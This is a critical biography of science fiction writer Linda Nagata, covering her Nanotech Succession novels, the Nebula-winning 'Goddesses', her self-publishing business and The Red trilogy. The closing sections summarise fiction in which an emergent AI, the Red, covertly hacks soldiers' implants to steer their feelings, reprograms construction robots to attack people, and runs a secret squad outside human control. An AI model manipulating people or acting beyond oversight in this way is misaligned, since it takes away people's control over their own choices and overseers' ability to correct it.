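# Linda Nagata: a science fiction career from The Bohr Maker to The Red trilogy and after

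## The first career, 1987 to 2003: nanotechnology novels and a Nebula for "Goddesses"

Linda Nagata (born 1960) is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy who lives on Maui, Hawaii. Most of her work is hard science fiction, which tries to keep its inventions consistent with known science. She first became known for stories about nanotechnology, which in her fiction means machines of molecular size that can build, repair or alter matter and living bodies. According to her website, she has written twenty-one novels, which fall into two careers. Between 1987 and 2003 she sold six novels and about ten shorter works to established publishers and magazines, and won two awards. She then published almost nothing for several years. Since 2010 she has self-published most of her work.

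Nagata's family moved from San Diego to Oahu when she was ten, and she earned a zoology degree from the University of Hawaii in 1982, according to *Linda Nagata* (2000), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. Her high school had one of the lowest academic ratings in the state, and in *About Me* she remembers it as isolating for someone who loved science and reading.

One university course seems to have influenced Nagata's fiction more than the rest of her degree. In her last semester she took a lecture class on biochemistry, which she called "revelatory" in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, a 2012 interview. She had already studied physiology, cell structure, evolution and ecology, and biochemistry gave her the mechanism underneath them all. When nanotechnology became a buzzword, she looked at it "mostly as a means toward designed life", so her molecular machines often behave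 like infections, glands and symbionts. In Locus' *Linda Nagata* (1997), she also described an interest in how a society would change all the way through, including how people live together and what they do for work, but little interest in a fast spaceship alone.

Nagata's first published story, "Spectral Expectations", appeared in the April 1987 issue of *Analog*, a hard science fiction magazine. *Analog* published two more of her stories by 1989, and she then published nothing until 1993. Her first novel came out eight years after her first story.

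Readers of Locus vote for the Locus Awards. Writers Write's *2000 Nebula Award Winners Announced* (2001) explains that active members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA) choose the Nebula winners. Nebulas from this period are dated a year before their ceremony, so the winners of the 2000 awards received them in April 2001. According to SF Encyclopedia, the date originally meant the year in which the winning stories came out. That was no longer strictly true by the 2000 awards, since three of the four fiction winners had appeared in 1999.

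### *The Bohr Maker*

Bantam Spectra published *The Bohr Maker* in paperback in April 1995. The novel is set on a future Earth where "makers" are programmable molecular machines. A wealthy bloc called the Commonwealth permits them but limits what they can do because it fears a cataclysm. Its police also operate outside its borders. In a review of the novel, tsana notes that they ignore minor offences in poorer countries and act only against what could threaten the Commonwealth's way of life.

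The maker in the title of *The Bohr Maker* was created by a man named Bohr, who has nothing to do with the physicist (DrNefario, 2013). It gives its carrier control over her own biochemistry and, in time, other people's, according to the publisher's description in Bookwire's *The Bohr Maker*. It also ignores the legal limits on artificial intelligence, and the police, who are restricted to legal nanotechnology, would have trouble containing anyone who used it.

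Nikko Jiang-Tibayan, an engineered post-human, needs the Bohr maker to stay alive. His creation required a temporary exemption from the law, and he will die when it expires. He sends an agent to steal the maker from the Commonwealth's vaults, but somebody beats the agent to death in a slum, and the maker passes to Phousita, an illiterate former prostitute who helps to feed a clan of street children. Kirstin Adair, the chief of the Commonwealth police and an occasional lover of Nikko's, has nuclear weapons and sets out to destroy what she regards as an infection.

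Nagata posted the opening chapter of *The Bohr Maker* on her blog in 2011, in *The Care & Feeding of Writers* (Nagata, 2011). It shows how she writes about people who encounter advanced technology with no schooling in it. Phousita finds the agent's body caught on a boom under a derelict warehouse. Her clan built the boom to collect "fluff", an edible brown foam that started to appear in the river a few years earlier. Fluff breaks corpses down into more fluff, and since it arrived the river has changed from a stinking sewer into drinkable water. Nobody in the clan understands it, and they thought it was a new kind of pollution until Arif, their leader, saw rats eating it. Arif's face is swollen and glows yellow, and he says a sorcerer poisoned him with a spell that displays his sins. Phousita wants to push the body back into the current because she doesn't know what evil the stranger may be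 carrying. Arif tells her that the spirit has gone, that the old magic is dead and that the man is food. As they force the corpse under water, its chest snaps open and a golden needle shoots into her breast.

So Phousita, who believes in spirits, predicts better than Arif the sceptic, who is wrong about what matters most. James Davis Nicoll, in *There could be no mercy in the application of Commonwealth law*, makes the similar point about the rest of the book that she takes the maker's effects for a curse, and in a sense they are one, since two powerful people are now hunting her. In SF Encyclopedia's *Nagata, Linda*, John Clute describes a more general pattern in which nanotechnology leaks out of the rich world into impoverished places, where others believe its carriers are possessed by supernatural powers and the carriers come to believe it too. Nicoll, who tends to regard nanotechnology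 in science fiction as another word for magic, grants that Nagata's makers can only work with the matter at hand and within their programming.

His main complaint is about Kirstin, a self-admiring fanatic who blackmails her opponents into sex. He counts her as the clearest sign that this is a first novel. The fault matters because the book gives the serious case for controlling nanotechnology to a monster. Nagata balances this a little by making Nikko's circle billionaires who plan to remake societies and ecosystems without much concern for the people in them, and Nicoll found it hard to choose between the two sides. Phousita is the one who thinks about the good of others, although DrNefario found her slightly too nice, and Nikko's brother Sandor too naive.

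The novel won the Locus Award for best first novel in 1996. The publisher came up with its title, which Nagata thinks is "terrible", though she admits that her own working title was worse.

### The rest of the Nanotech Succession

Three more novels share this history, and the four eventually became known as the Nanotech Succession. *Tech-Heaven*, published second, is set earliest, followed by *The Bohr Maker*, *Deception Well* and *Vast* in order of publication. Nagata estimated in 1997 that the series might span 4,000 years.

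*Tech-Heaven* (December 1995) is about the politics that come before the technology. When Katie Kishida's husband Tom dies suddenly, she has his body frozen in liquid nitrogen at −196 degrees Celsius, hoping that later medicine can repair and revive him. This practice, called cryonics, exists today, though nobody has yet revived a patient. In the novel, cryonics sets off a public fight over costly life extension and overpopulation, with Tom's sister, a senator, opposing Katie. Over some thirty years, Katie defends the frozen body and pushes the necessary research along, though most of the science happens offstage.

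The first chapter of *Tech-Heaven* jumps to the end of that time. Katie is sixty-four and a fugitive, riding a remote-controlled steel mannequin into the Chilean Andes, where her cryonics company has hidden its dead in an old copper mine. She has a bootleg rejuvenation kit and a six-inch needle that can pierce a frozen skull. In the howl of the ventilation turbines she hears Tom telling her that he does not want to come back, and she answers that she isn't offering him a choice. This is an uncomfortable opening for a novel that broadly favors life extension. Consent is a real difficulty for cryonics because the one person whose wishes should settle the matter cannot express them.

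*Deception Well* (February 1997) moves the series away from Earth. More than two thousand years after *The Bohr Maker*, people have settled many star systems, and the Chenzeme, automated warships left over from an alien war some thirty million years old, are destroying the settlements. Jupiter Apolinario, a prophet with an army of fourteen thousand men, women and children, wants to lead his followers down to the planet Deception Well, where he promises them an ecstatic communion and safety from the warships. The only way down is a space elevator, and the city of Silk sits on it, two hundred miles above the surface. The novel opens with Jupiter's eight-year-old son, Lot, crawling through an air duct to let the army out of a sealed loading bay. He repeats to himself that he believes, and pictures the communion as a giant slime creature that will eat them all. The attack fails, Jupiter disappears,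 and Lot grows up among the people who stopped him.

As an adolescent, Lot finds that, like his father, he gives off psychoactive compounds that make others love and follow him. Nagata's biochemistry course had shown her molecular mechanisms for large-scale effects in living things, and here she invents one for religious devotion. Publishers Weekly's review, *Deception Well*, praised the satire of organised religion, democracy and youth culture in scenes where crowds succumb to this chemically induced love, but found Lot's search for his father dramatically unsatisfying. Nagata billed the book as a "far-future cult thriller" in a passage that Crosby (1997), in *SCIFI*, copied to a mailing list. She took its central tension from complexity theory, which places life on the boundary between order and disorder. Crosby thought her themes "certainly Transhumanist", meaning sympathetic to using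 technology to go beyond the human body and mind.

*Vast* was the first direct sequel Nagata had written. Locus dated it to 1999 in its 2000 interview, which looks like a mistake. Nagata's bibliography and Bookwire's *Vast*, a book-trade record, both give August 1998, and Author Wars' *Vast* transcribes the same month from the first printing.

*Vast* is one long chase. Lot, his friend Urban, and Clemantine, who has lost her world to the Chenzeme, are looking for the source of the Chenzeme warships aboard *Null Boundary*, a starship thousands of years old. The ship's mind is Nikko, the man who was about to run out of legal life in *The Bohr Maker* and who now exists mostly as an electronic pattern. There is no faster-than-light travel, and the ship cruises at four tenths of the speed of light. When the novel opens, a Chenzeme warship has hunted it for 150 years and needs another 125 days to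 bring its laser within range. Nikko gets through the centuries by living in intervals of ninety seconds. At the end of each, if nothing has gone wrong, he discards the memory and starts again, so the whole voyage seems to him to last a minute and a half.

The novel's best invention is the enemy warship's mind. A layer of "philosopher cells" coats the hull, a billion tiny minds that pit their opinions against one another. When neighbouring cells approve of an opinion, the cell that offered it gains more and stronger connections; when they disapprove, it becomes isolated. Alliances form and break a thousand times a second, and the cells seldom reach consensus, but this clumsy process still steers the ship. *Null Boundary*'s crew have grown a layer of the same cells on their own hull as a disguise. Lot can talk to them through glands on his cheeks, while Nikko can sense their mood but can't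 understand what they mean.

*Vast* has the highest reputation of the four. The novelists Gregory Benford, Alastair Reynolds and Wil McCarthy all praised it, and Reynolds said it had haunted his dreams. Nagata uses these remarks to promote the book, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but Reynolds has also named it as an influence on two of his own novels, and Nicoll remembers it as the best of the series. *Russell Letson Reviews Edges by Linda Nagata* (Letson, 2019), which covers the first book in a later sequel series, groups the Succession with the work of Iain M. Banks, Greg Bear and Greg Egan, and identifies Olaf Stapledon, the British writer of cosmic future histories, as their common ancestor. Clute also sees Stapledon's influence in the series. He finds "a moderate tendency to overplot" in Nagata's work in general, which seems fair given that these books combine a cult, a siege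 and a thirty-million-year-old war in a single volume.

### "Goddesses"

Nagata first wrote "Goddesses", the novella that won her a Nebula, for a planned anthology of fiction and non-fiction about a positive future. The editor wanted a lead story that included a list of specific technologies, and it was the first story she had written to anyone's specifications. The anthology then fell through. According to Nagata in *Goddesses & Other Stories*, she cut the parts that did not much interest her, reworked the rest to her own taste and sold the result to Ellen Datlow, the fiction editor of SciFi.com. The site serialized it from July 4, 2000.

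"Goddesses" opens with two strands. In southern India a corporation called Global Shear has a ten-year contract to run the civil administration of a poor district, including its taxes and property records. A flat tax supplies most of its income, so it earns more as the region's sixteen million people grow richer. Michael Fielding, the new district director, is with a colleague when she gives birth, and sees the midwife's face fall because the healthy baby is a girl. The staff are used to boys, and the father suspects that sex selection begins well before birth. Meanwhile, beside the Missouri River, Cody Graham's company is using natural and engineered bacteria to clean pesticides out of flooded farmland.

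The story still shows the commission's optimism, as polluted land recovers and nobody starves in Cody's America. But Nagata does not present the Indian experiment as innocent. Fielding's superior warns him that people will accuse the company of corrupting traditional culture, "and it will be true". She answers that most people there are poor and that self-interest will persuade them. The story also raises the harder question of whether a company with a profit to make should have that power, and it is more interesting for doing so this early.

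"Goddesses" won the 2000 Nebula for best novella at a ceremony in Beverly Hills on April 28, 2001. It was the first of her stories to reach the ballot, according to Locus' *Nebula Awards Winners* (2001), and Datlow accepted the award for her. Nagata calls it the first "e-fiction" to win a Nebula. SFWA's *2000 Nebula Awards* doesn't mention this, but it lists the publisher as Sci Fiction, the site's fiction section, and all five rival novellas came from print magazines. The winning fiction of the previous two years also came from print, judging by the lists in Locus' *Nebula Awards Winners* (2000) and *Nebula Awards Winners* (1999). Before that, there was little professional fiction on the web that could have won, so her claim seems correct. The novella appeared in print in 2002, in that year's Nebula anthology.

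### *Limit of Vision* and *Memory*

By 2000 Nagata had had enough of nanotechnology and wanted to work at a larger scale, "micro, instead of nano". *Limit of Vision*, which Tor Books published in April 2001, takes its name from artificial life forms called LOVs, which are just about big enough to see. She told Locus that each consists of heavily modified human neural tissue inside a shell like that of a diatom, a single-celled alga. Their makers officially developed them to treat certain brain diseases, but soon continued the work because the science fascinated them. Eventually they adapted the LOVs to live in symbiosis with people, so that the implants and the brain form a single system.

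The people who try this feel more aware of their emotions, more in control of them and more interested in the world. Nagata was arguing here that people who are deeply involved in something think better, work more intensely and get farther. She said that popular culture since *Star Trek* has instead pictured the intelligent mind as a logical one that thinks clearly once it has stripped emotion away. She offered her view as an observation about life, without evidence, and it doesn't separate effort from judgement. Strong feeling may keep a person working on a problem without improving her judgement of it.

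The plot supports that worry. Three young biotechnologists illegally implant LOVs in themselves. One of them, Gabrielle Villanti, goes into a trance while linked to an experimental colony and dies of exhaustion, and her death exposes the experiment. The colony then breaks its laboratory loose from a space station and comes down off the coast of Vietnam, where a journalist and a band of children become involved with the LOVs while the authorities try to wipe them out. Nagata told Locus that the opponents' terror was "a rational terror, to be sure", a concession she never made for Kirstin Adair. Publishers Weekly called *Limit of Vision* "genuinely innovative in conception" in a notice that Books.org reprints. Clute compares the massed LOVs to a distributed computer network, a hive mind without consciousness, which makes them much like the philosopher cells.

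Nagata meant her next novel to be a fantasy, but within about two hours of plotting, it had turned into science fiction. *Memory* (Tor, April 2003) takes place on an artificial world where a luminous fog called silver rises at night, rewriting the landscape and swallowing anyone it catches. The inhabitants, who call themselves players, live one life after another, and their talents and even partners carry over. Jubilee, the narrator, loses her brother Jolly to the silver when she is ten. At seventeen she meets a stranger who has walked out of it and asks about Jolly as if he were alive.

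In *Memory*, as in *The Bohr Maker*, people take technology for the supernatural. Readers of the earlier book can correct Phousita because Nikko and the police know what a maker is. In *Memory* the players credit their world to a goddess and Jubilee tells the story herself, so the reader has no informed outsider to rely on. Clute doubts that readers can trust Jubilee at all, and suspects a game in which the characters die and return to perfect their performances. He also complains of the "many incomplete strands".

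*Memory* received warm trade reviews. Books.org's page for the novel collects several, including one from Publishers Weekly that predicted it was bound to win Nagata new fans. Goodreads lists it as a finalist for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a prize for the best science fiction novel of the year. Nagata thought it might be her best book, but she told Lightspeed that it "went nowhere" and that nobody wanted a sequel. On her blog she partly blamed the publisher, Tor, which she felt had given it little support. Tor did issue two paperback editions, in 2004 and 2006, so it had not dropped the book outright, and without sales figures it is hard to say how much additional support would have helped. The novel's loose ends remained unresolved until 2019, when she revealed that Jubilee's world belonged to the Nanotech universe after all, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Recommendation memory* (2019)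 reports.

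## Mythic Island Press and the publishing history of The Red

Nagata had given up on writing as a career before *Memory* was published, and from 2000 to 2008 she worked full time as a web programmer. She told Lightspeed that her first writing career ended with *Memory* in 2003, but in *Highly Distractible* (2013), a page of her blog, she wrote that she more or less walked away around 2000. Both accounts can be true, because *Memory* was still awaiting publication when she stopped, and she already expected it to fail. It sold 10,543 copies in four years, which she called "a spectacular market failure by any measure" in *The Sadness of Memory* (2011).

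The main reason was money. Six novels had brought her good reviews and two awards but no meaningful income, and she felt that she had failed and could do nothing about it. In the comments under *For the curious* (2013), she recalled the "absolute glow" of a steady paycheck. She nearly stopped writing while she worked as a programmer, but she did finish a fantasy novel, which no publisher bought. In June 2007 she began selling *Skye Object 3270a*, a young-adult novel set in the world of *Deception Well*, from her website as a five-dollar PDF.

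When the recession ended the programming job, Nagata owned the rights to all six of her novels. Books went out of print quickly in the 1990s, and each time one of hers did, she immediately demanded the rights back. In an online question session in October 2015, she called this one of the few things she did right early on. She also already knew how to build an ebook from her work as a programmer, because an ebook is essentially a document in HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages. She told Sharon Browning, in *5 Questions for Linda Nagata*, that she had quit writing over "too much heartbreak, too little money" and wanted to come back, though not on the old terms.

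Nagata dates her company, Mythic Island Press, to 2010, and *Old Novels into New* (2010) describes how she registered it in Hawaii that year. However, the bibliography on her website credits the 2007 PDF to Mythic Island Press. Her announcement at the time, *Skye Object 3270a* (2007), mentions only "my publishing website MythicIsland.com". Either she used the name before the company legally existed, or she added it to the bibliography later.

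Mythic Island Press began by reissuing Nagata's older novels. *Tech-Heaven* and *The Bohr Maker* were on sale for Amazon's Kindle by November 6, 2010, and *Deception Well* and *Vast* followed that month. She made the covers herself from stock photographs and a picture of a galaxy that her daughter had taken. She invented the series name "Nanotech Succession" for these editions, twelve years after the last volume first appeared, and numbered the books in the order of their fictional history. *Limit of Vision* and *Memory* came out as ebooks early in 2011.

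Nagata came to love the business because she was in control. Her publisher had put giant bugs on the cover of *Limit of Vision*, and the back cover of *Memory* got basic facts about its world wrong. Authors can rarely change such things after publication. As her own publisher, she could change a cover or a price whenever she liked, and within months she replaced her homemade Nanotech covers with Bruce Jensen's paintings from the original paperbacks.

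Nagata's control over her books did not get them into bookshops. Her paperbacks were printed on demand, as customers ordered them. When *Vast* came out this way in 2011 at $13.95, Nagata explained that shops could get a discount of only 20 percent, instead of the usual 45 to 55 percent. A shop would make $2.79 on each copy, when it could expect more than $6 on a traditional publisher's book at the same price.

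### The Puzzle Lands fantasies

While she was reissuing the old novels, Nagata decided she needed something new to sell, and quickly. She started *The Dread Hammer* in late December 2010 and published it in late April 2011. It is a short, darkly comic fantasy about Ketty, a shepherdess running away from an unwanted marriage, who prays for help on a forest road. Smoke, a young murderer who is not entirely human, comes to her aid. He had been waiting there to kill travelers, but he falls in love with her instead. He has also deserted from an army that wants him back for his talent for killing.

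The speed left Nagata without a publishing team's reassurance, a drawback she described two weeks before publication on the blog page that opens with *The Dread Hammer by Trey Shiels* (2011). Nobody who sold books professionally had seen the title or the cover. The artist had not read the novel, and no woman except Nagata had finished it. At a publishing house, she wrote, an editor would at least have agreed with her that the book was good and the title effective. The team might still get things wrong, but "confidence goes up in committee", and she worked better and faster when she was confident.

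She published the book as Trey Shiels, an open pen name. In *The Pen Name* (2011), she explained that she used it because she was moving from hard science fiction to fantasy and because she had come to suspect that "Linda Nagata" was not the best name to write under, a remark she linked to the arguments at the time about women in science fiction. She wanted to see whether strangers would buy more books by Shiels, though she admitted that she could never isolate the name's effect on sales. Out of habit, she put her real name at the top of every left-hand page of the print edition. Fixing this cost $110 and took a couple of weeks.

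Sales were slow, and Nagata decided that the pen name was a mistake. She reissued the book under her own name in February 2012 and published a sequel, *Hepen the Watcher*, a month later. SF Encyclopedia calls the pair's feminist reading of a demon-haunted "primitive" world "powerfully couched". Nagata enjoyed writing the two books more than most of her others and would have continued, but her fantasy did not sell as well as her science fiction.

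Before releasing the sequel, she considered offering both books to publishers. *Why I Didn't Try to Sell Hepen the Watcher to Traditional Publishing* (2012) explains why she decided against it. She pictured months of silence, a low offer, a contract she could not accept, more months of negotiation, and then publishing the books herself anyway. Much of this was based on what she had read and heard from other writers. Her earlier books had never sold enough for her royalties to cover the advances, so she also expected to give up the new ones, "possibly in perpetuity", for a small sum.

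### Publishing *The Red: First Light*

*The Red: First Light* is a near-future military novel about an American lieutenant, James Shelley. It grew out of a short story, "Through Your Eyes", that Nagata wrote in spring 2012. She meant the story to stand alone but wanted to know what happened to its hero. She expected the novel to be hard to market and did not offer it to any publisher. In the 2015 interview *Mission Complete*, she admitted to having "a chip on my shoulder" about traditional publishing and no patience left for it.

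According to *How I Self-Published The Red* (2013), Nagata began the novel in early June 2012 and had a very rough draft by the end of September. She rewrote it, and four volunteer readers commented on the new version. In late December she sent it to the novelist Judith Tarr, a professional editor whom she paid herself, and she spent January on the final revision.

Tarr returned the manuscript with more than 700 comments. Nagata was devastated and, at times, furious. She then went through the comments one by one, ignored a fair number, acted on most, and added about 10,000 words. She thought the novel was much better as a result. Self-published books can therefore be heavily edited, although Nagata, unlike an author under contract, could overrule her editor whenever she chose.

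A professional copyeditor quoted $2,000 to $3,000 to check grammar and consistency. Nagata could not justify the expense, so a fellow member of the writers' cooperative Book View Café copyedited the book. Her daughter painted the cover. Nagata coded the ebook in less than a day and laid out the print edition in two or three. The ebook went on sale around March 11, 2013, and the paperback followed about three weeks later, less than ten months after she had started writing the book.

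In October 2013 Nagata argued that self-publishing made financial sense for her. Selling ten thousand copies through a publisher would neither impress the publisher nor noticeably raise her income, but she kept a bigger share of the price on her own, so the same sales "would look very nice to me". *Memory* had sold roughly that number, and she had called it a spectacular failure. Her argument is sound but depends on low upfront costs, and hers were low partly because a colleague and a relative had helped. She had not yet sold ten thousand copies on her own, and wrote that she was not yet an independent success story.

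Getting the book noticed was harder than making it. In August 2013, Nagata wrote in *First "Official" Review* (2013) that *The Red: First Light* was still not in bookshops and that her publicity had not been enough. Russell Letson had just reviewed it in Locus, nearly five months after publication, and as far as she knew, this was its first review in a standard outlet. In *Guest Post @ Far Beyond Reality* (2015), she gave a great deal of credit to Stefan Raets's review on Tor.com.

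### The award shortlists

On February 25, 2014, SFWA announced that *The Red: First Light* was one of eight novels shortlisted for the 2013 Nebula. Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* won. In May, Nagata's novel also became a finalist for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which a jury decides. There were fifteen finalists, more than in any other recent year, as Nagata noted in *The John W. Campbell Memorial Award* (2014).

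People often describe the book as the first self-published novel on a Nebula shortlist. Nagata made the claim in *2013 Nebula Nominee* (2014) on the day of the announcement, but wrote that she had not done the research and was passing on the consensus on Twitter. Gizmodo's *Nebula-nominated author Linda Nagata is here to answer questions!* and Barnes & Noble's *The Red* then stated the claim as fact, and so did Nagata in later biographies. Neither article mentions a check of earlier ballots. SFWA's record of her nominations confirms the year, the category and Mythic Island Press as publisher, but does not describe the book as the first self-published nominee.

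Even so, the claim is probably right. Before ebooks, a self-published novel had little chance of reaching enough SFWA members to get onto the ballot, and ebooks had been selling in quantity for only a few years when the novel was shortlisted. Confirming the claim would require checking the publisher of every novel shortlisted since the 1960s. Lightspeed's *Book Reviews* (2016) repeats it but dates the shortlisting to 2012, which is impossible because Nagata did not finish revising the novel until January 2013.

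The shortlisting is weak evidence that a newcomer could get a book shortlisted the same way. When a reader asked how she had got the book noticed, Nagata said she had an advantage over new writers. People in the field remembered her from the 1990s, and she had been selling short stories again since about 2011. The voters were fellow professionals, and many would have known her name.

### The sale to Saga Press

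After the Nebula nomination, Nagata talked with her longtime agent, who had had little to do since she began self-publishing. He read *The Red: First Light*, loved it, and asked to auction it with its sequel and an unwritten third novel. She added up what the book had earned and what it might earn in the next year or two, and decided that an auction was worth trying if she could walk away from it. *An Offer I Couldn't Refuse* (2014) announced in September that Joe Monti had bought all three novels for Saga Press, a new imprint of Simon & Schuster. She kept the rights for the United Kingdom and Australia.

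The deal delayed the sequel. Nagata had planned to publish it herself in May 2014, while the Nebula was still in the news, but during the auction she agreed to a request to hold it back. She called this a gamble because it meant giving up "a wonderful publicity opportunity". After signing, she also withdrew her own edition of the first book, which stayed off the market until the following summer. In return, she hoped that a large publisher would make her better known and help sell her older novels, which might bring her a reasonable income from writing for essentially the first time.

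Saga changed little in the text because Nagata and Monti had agreed before the contract that a book with two award nominations did not need extensive revision. They polished some details and terminology and shortened the title to *The Red*. It came out in hardcover, paperback, ebook and audio on June 30, 2015. *The Trials* followed in August, fifteen months later than Nagata had first planned, and *Going Dark* in November. Mythic Island Press issued the British ebooks alongside them.

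With the last volume about to appear, Nagata named two advantages of traditional publishing: better distribution, and more reviewers willing to consider a book. She was still promoting *The Red* as much as she had when she published it herself. Publishers Weekly called the book a "powerful military SF trilogy opener" and, according to the author's note to Nagata's *The Martian Obelisk*, named it one of the best books of 2015. *Going Dark* was a runner-up for the Campbell Memorial Award.

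### "The breakout novel that wasn't"

Sales never matched the reviews. In *The breakout novel that wasn't* (April 2025), Nagata wrote that she, her agent and her editor had expected the book to make her name, but that sales "never amounted to much". She stopped promoting the trilogy once it was obvious that it would not earn out.

An invented example shows why that was a sensible decision. Suppose a publisher pays an author a $30,000 advance and credits her with a royalty of $1 a copy. The book earns out after selling 30,000 copies. If it sells 12,000, her account is still $18,000 short. She keeps the non-refundable advance, but the next 18,000 copies would bring her nothing, so any money or time she spends on selling them is a loss. If she gets the rights back and makes $3 on each ebook she sells herself, a thousand copies bring in $3,000.

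So an author whose book fails to earn out its advance was not necessarily paid badly. Nagata does not give the size of her advance or the number of copies sold, so readers cannot tell whether she would have made more by staying independent. Her account does show that distribution and good reviews, which she had credited to traditional publishers, were not enough to sell this trilogy.

Getting the rights back had become harder since the 1990s. Publishers then paid to store unsold copies, so they soon let slow sellers go out of print and had little reason to keep the rights. Ebooks, which had given Nagata a second career with her old novels, cost nothing to store, so a publisher can leave a title on sale indefinitely and keep the rights even if almost nobody buys it.

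Nagata first asked for the trilogy back two or three years before 2025, and the publisher refused. She asked again early in 2025, expecting another refusal, but this time it agreed. She updated her British ebooks and released them worldwide, although according to her page for the book, Amazon was slow to allow sales in North America. Saga kept the right to sell its remaining print copies, and the audiobooks stayed on sale. She then paid to advertise the first volume at a reduced price in a newsletter with a very large circulation, which made sense again now that the proceeds were hers.

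In January 2026 Nagata cleared out her old business files (blog page headed *Recommended Reading…*, 2026). She threw away most of the royalty statements, "each one more discouraging than the last". The only papers she thought she really needed to keep were the letters returning her rights.

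## The Red trilogy: soldiers, war for profit and an AI that steers people

The Red trilogy grew out of two unrelated short stories. One introduced the Red, the artificial intelligence that gives the series its name, and the other introduced James Shelley, the soldier it uses.

The Red first appeared in *Nightside on Callisto* (Lightspeed, 2012). In the story, four elderly women, three of them about a hundred years old, land on a moon of Jupiter to build an ice mine. They work for the Shell Cities, a union of orbital habitats that has spent decades keeping the Red out. On Earth, the Red is "a relentless tide of information and influence" that guides billions of people toward goals nobody can identify. Jayne, the main character, has fought it for most of her life but still can't say whether it is alive or aware, and she has no opinion on whether it is good.

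Jayne thinks her team is out of the Red's reach, because light-speed signal delay confines it to Earth's neighborhood. Then the station's ten construction robots stop taking orders. They blow in the bedroom's ice roof, and one of the women dies. The team's engineer traces the trouble to a foil-thin wafer, hidden in the landing pod, that gave the robots new instructions and changed their access codes. The robots can learn, although they are not self-aware. After Jayne hits one with a plastic rod, others turn up carrying steel bars. The mine needs the robots, so the women have to trap them, switch them off and reset them instead of smashing them.

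The Red never appears directly. One of the soldiers immediately decides that it sabotaged the mission in order to stop the Shell Cities from growing, which is a reasonable guess. Nagata told Lightspeed that the Red "was born in the writing of this story" as an extension of current trends, and that she soon suspected it was the seed of her next hard science fiction novel. She was also proud of how little she had explained, because novelists "like to explain stuff".

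Shelley comes from "Through Your Eyes", which *Asimov's Science Fiction* published in spring 2013. Nagata described it as a near-future story about technology and civil rights. She said in *Mission Complete* that she knew she had a novel when she noticed that a background detail in the story implied Shelley would end up in the US Army. When the novel opens, he has tried political activism once, accepted a plea bargain and become a lieutenant.

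### The wars and the equipment

Nagata called the first novel "day-after-tomorrow fiction". In it, the United States is always fighting a small war somewhere. Extremely wealthy people control the government, and some of them own defense companies that would lose their business without a war. "There needs to be a war going on somewhere", Shelley says. Since he doesn't believe in the cause, he concentrates on protecting civilians and keeping his soldiers alive.

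Nagata told the novelist Toby Neal, who knows her personally, that the book's themes included the government's apparent determination to be at war forever and the vast sums it paid private companies to support its wars. Neal writes in *The beauty of a good read* that Nagata read Lawrence Lessig's *Republic, Lost*, a study of money and influence in American politics, while revising the book, and felt that it supported some of her extrapolations. In *Someone to watch over us* (Nicoll, 2015), James Nicoll observes that Nagata's America develops from the real one without a sudden break, and he compares its citizens to a frog in slowly warming water.

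Shelley commands a Linked Combat Squad, whose soldiers share information through several devices:

- The skullnet, a skullcap that works with implants in the brain, keeps a soldier's moods steady and helps him cope with the trauma of combat.
- The overlay, a set of implants on Shelley's eyes, labels people and targets in his field of view and handles his communications. Most of the squad use visors instead.
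- Guidance is a remote staff of handlers. Shelley's handler, whom he knows as Delphi, watches the battlefield with him and talks to him throughout a mission.
- The "angel" is a drone that shows the squad the ground from above.
- The "dead sister" is a powered exoskeleton, named for its resemblance to human bones.

These devices make a squad much more dangerous, but outsiders can also break into most of them. Anyone who controls them can use the overlay to change what Shelley sees and the skullnet to change how he feels about it. The army accepts the risk because it believes its own network is secure. It also likes that the devices let Shelley's superiors monitor what he does, and even what he feels, almost around the clock.

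### The three novels (plots revealed)

*The Red: First Light* begins in the African Sahel, where Shelley's squad hunts insurgents at night. He is known for his hunches. Several times he senses danger just before it arrives, and acting on these hunches saves his soldiers. Some people around him think God is speaking to him. Shelley grew up in an agnostic home and has never taken religion seriously, but he has no better explanation. He then loses both legs in an attack he seems to have known about in advance, and the army gives him robotic ones through an experimental program.

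Shelley's superiors investigate his hunches and find that something has broken into his implants and is sending him messages below the level of his awareness. The source is the Red, which influences him through feelings rather than orders. He acts on them because he already wants to keep his squad alive.

Then, on Coma Day, nuclear explosions hit communications centers across the United States. A "dragon", the novels' word for a member of the super-rich, has ordered the bombings to destroy the Red. They fail because the Red has spread too far through the world's networks, and the country is left in ruins and looking for someone to blame. Shelley's squad goes after the person responsible in an unauthorized mission called First Light, which ends with an American citizen facing trial abroad.

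In *The Trials*, the soldiers come home to a court-martial for treason. They expected this and want to use the courtroom to expose corruption in the chain of command. Nagata relied on the government's *Manual for Courts-Martial* for the procedure, along with transcripts from the trial of Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who leaked classified files. That trial was in progress while Nagata wrote the opening, and a press freedom group had used crowdfunded donations to hire a stenographer and put the transcripts online.

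Crowds demonstrate in support of the squad, and its members receive pardons and leave the army. Shelley goes to New York and finally meets Delphi. But some of the nuclear warheads are still missing, and the private organization that sponsored First Light recruits the squad to find them. The search takes Shelley across the country, over the Atlantic and then into orbit.

Rumors of the Red have now reached the public, and Shelley has begun to wonder about his own decisions. The question in the cover description, which Nagata (2015) posted on her blog, is whether his choices are really his or the Red's, and whether the answer matters when millions of lives are at stake. It probably doesn't matter to the millions, since finding a warhead protects them equally well whoever decided to look for it, but it matters to Shelley, and he has no good way to find out. Sincerely believing in the mission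 wouldn't settle the question, because the skullnet can affect sincere feelings too.

*Going Dark* takes place about a year and a half later. Shelley has let his family and friends think he is dead and has joined ETM-71, a secret Existential Threat Management squad. The Red directs it and picks its missions, which are supposed to prevent people from wiping out the human race. The soldiers believe in this work enough to give up everyone they love for it.

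The opening mission goes wrong and starts an accidental war in the Arctic. The cover copy on Nagata's blog (2015) blames the Red's "increasingly erratic behavior". As the squad moves on to the Middle East, Shelley learns that clever people can fool the Red, and that some hope to take control of it and rule the world. He worries about the Red's goals in the first two books, but in the third he also has to worry that someone may be using it, and that an order that seems to come from the Red may have started with somebody else.

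### What kind of AI the Red is

The Red is an emergent AI that arose from existing programs and that nobody designed as a whole. Characters have two main theories about its origin. It may have begun as a marketing program that worked without people noticing, or as a hacking tool that a defense contractor built to search security systems for hidden back doors. Together the theories account for what it does to Shelley, since a marketing program learns what moves people and a hacking tool gets into places where it doesn't belong.

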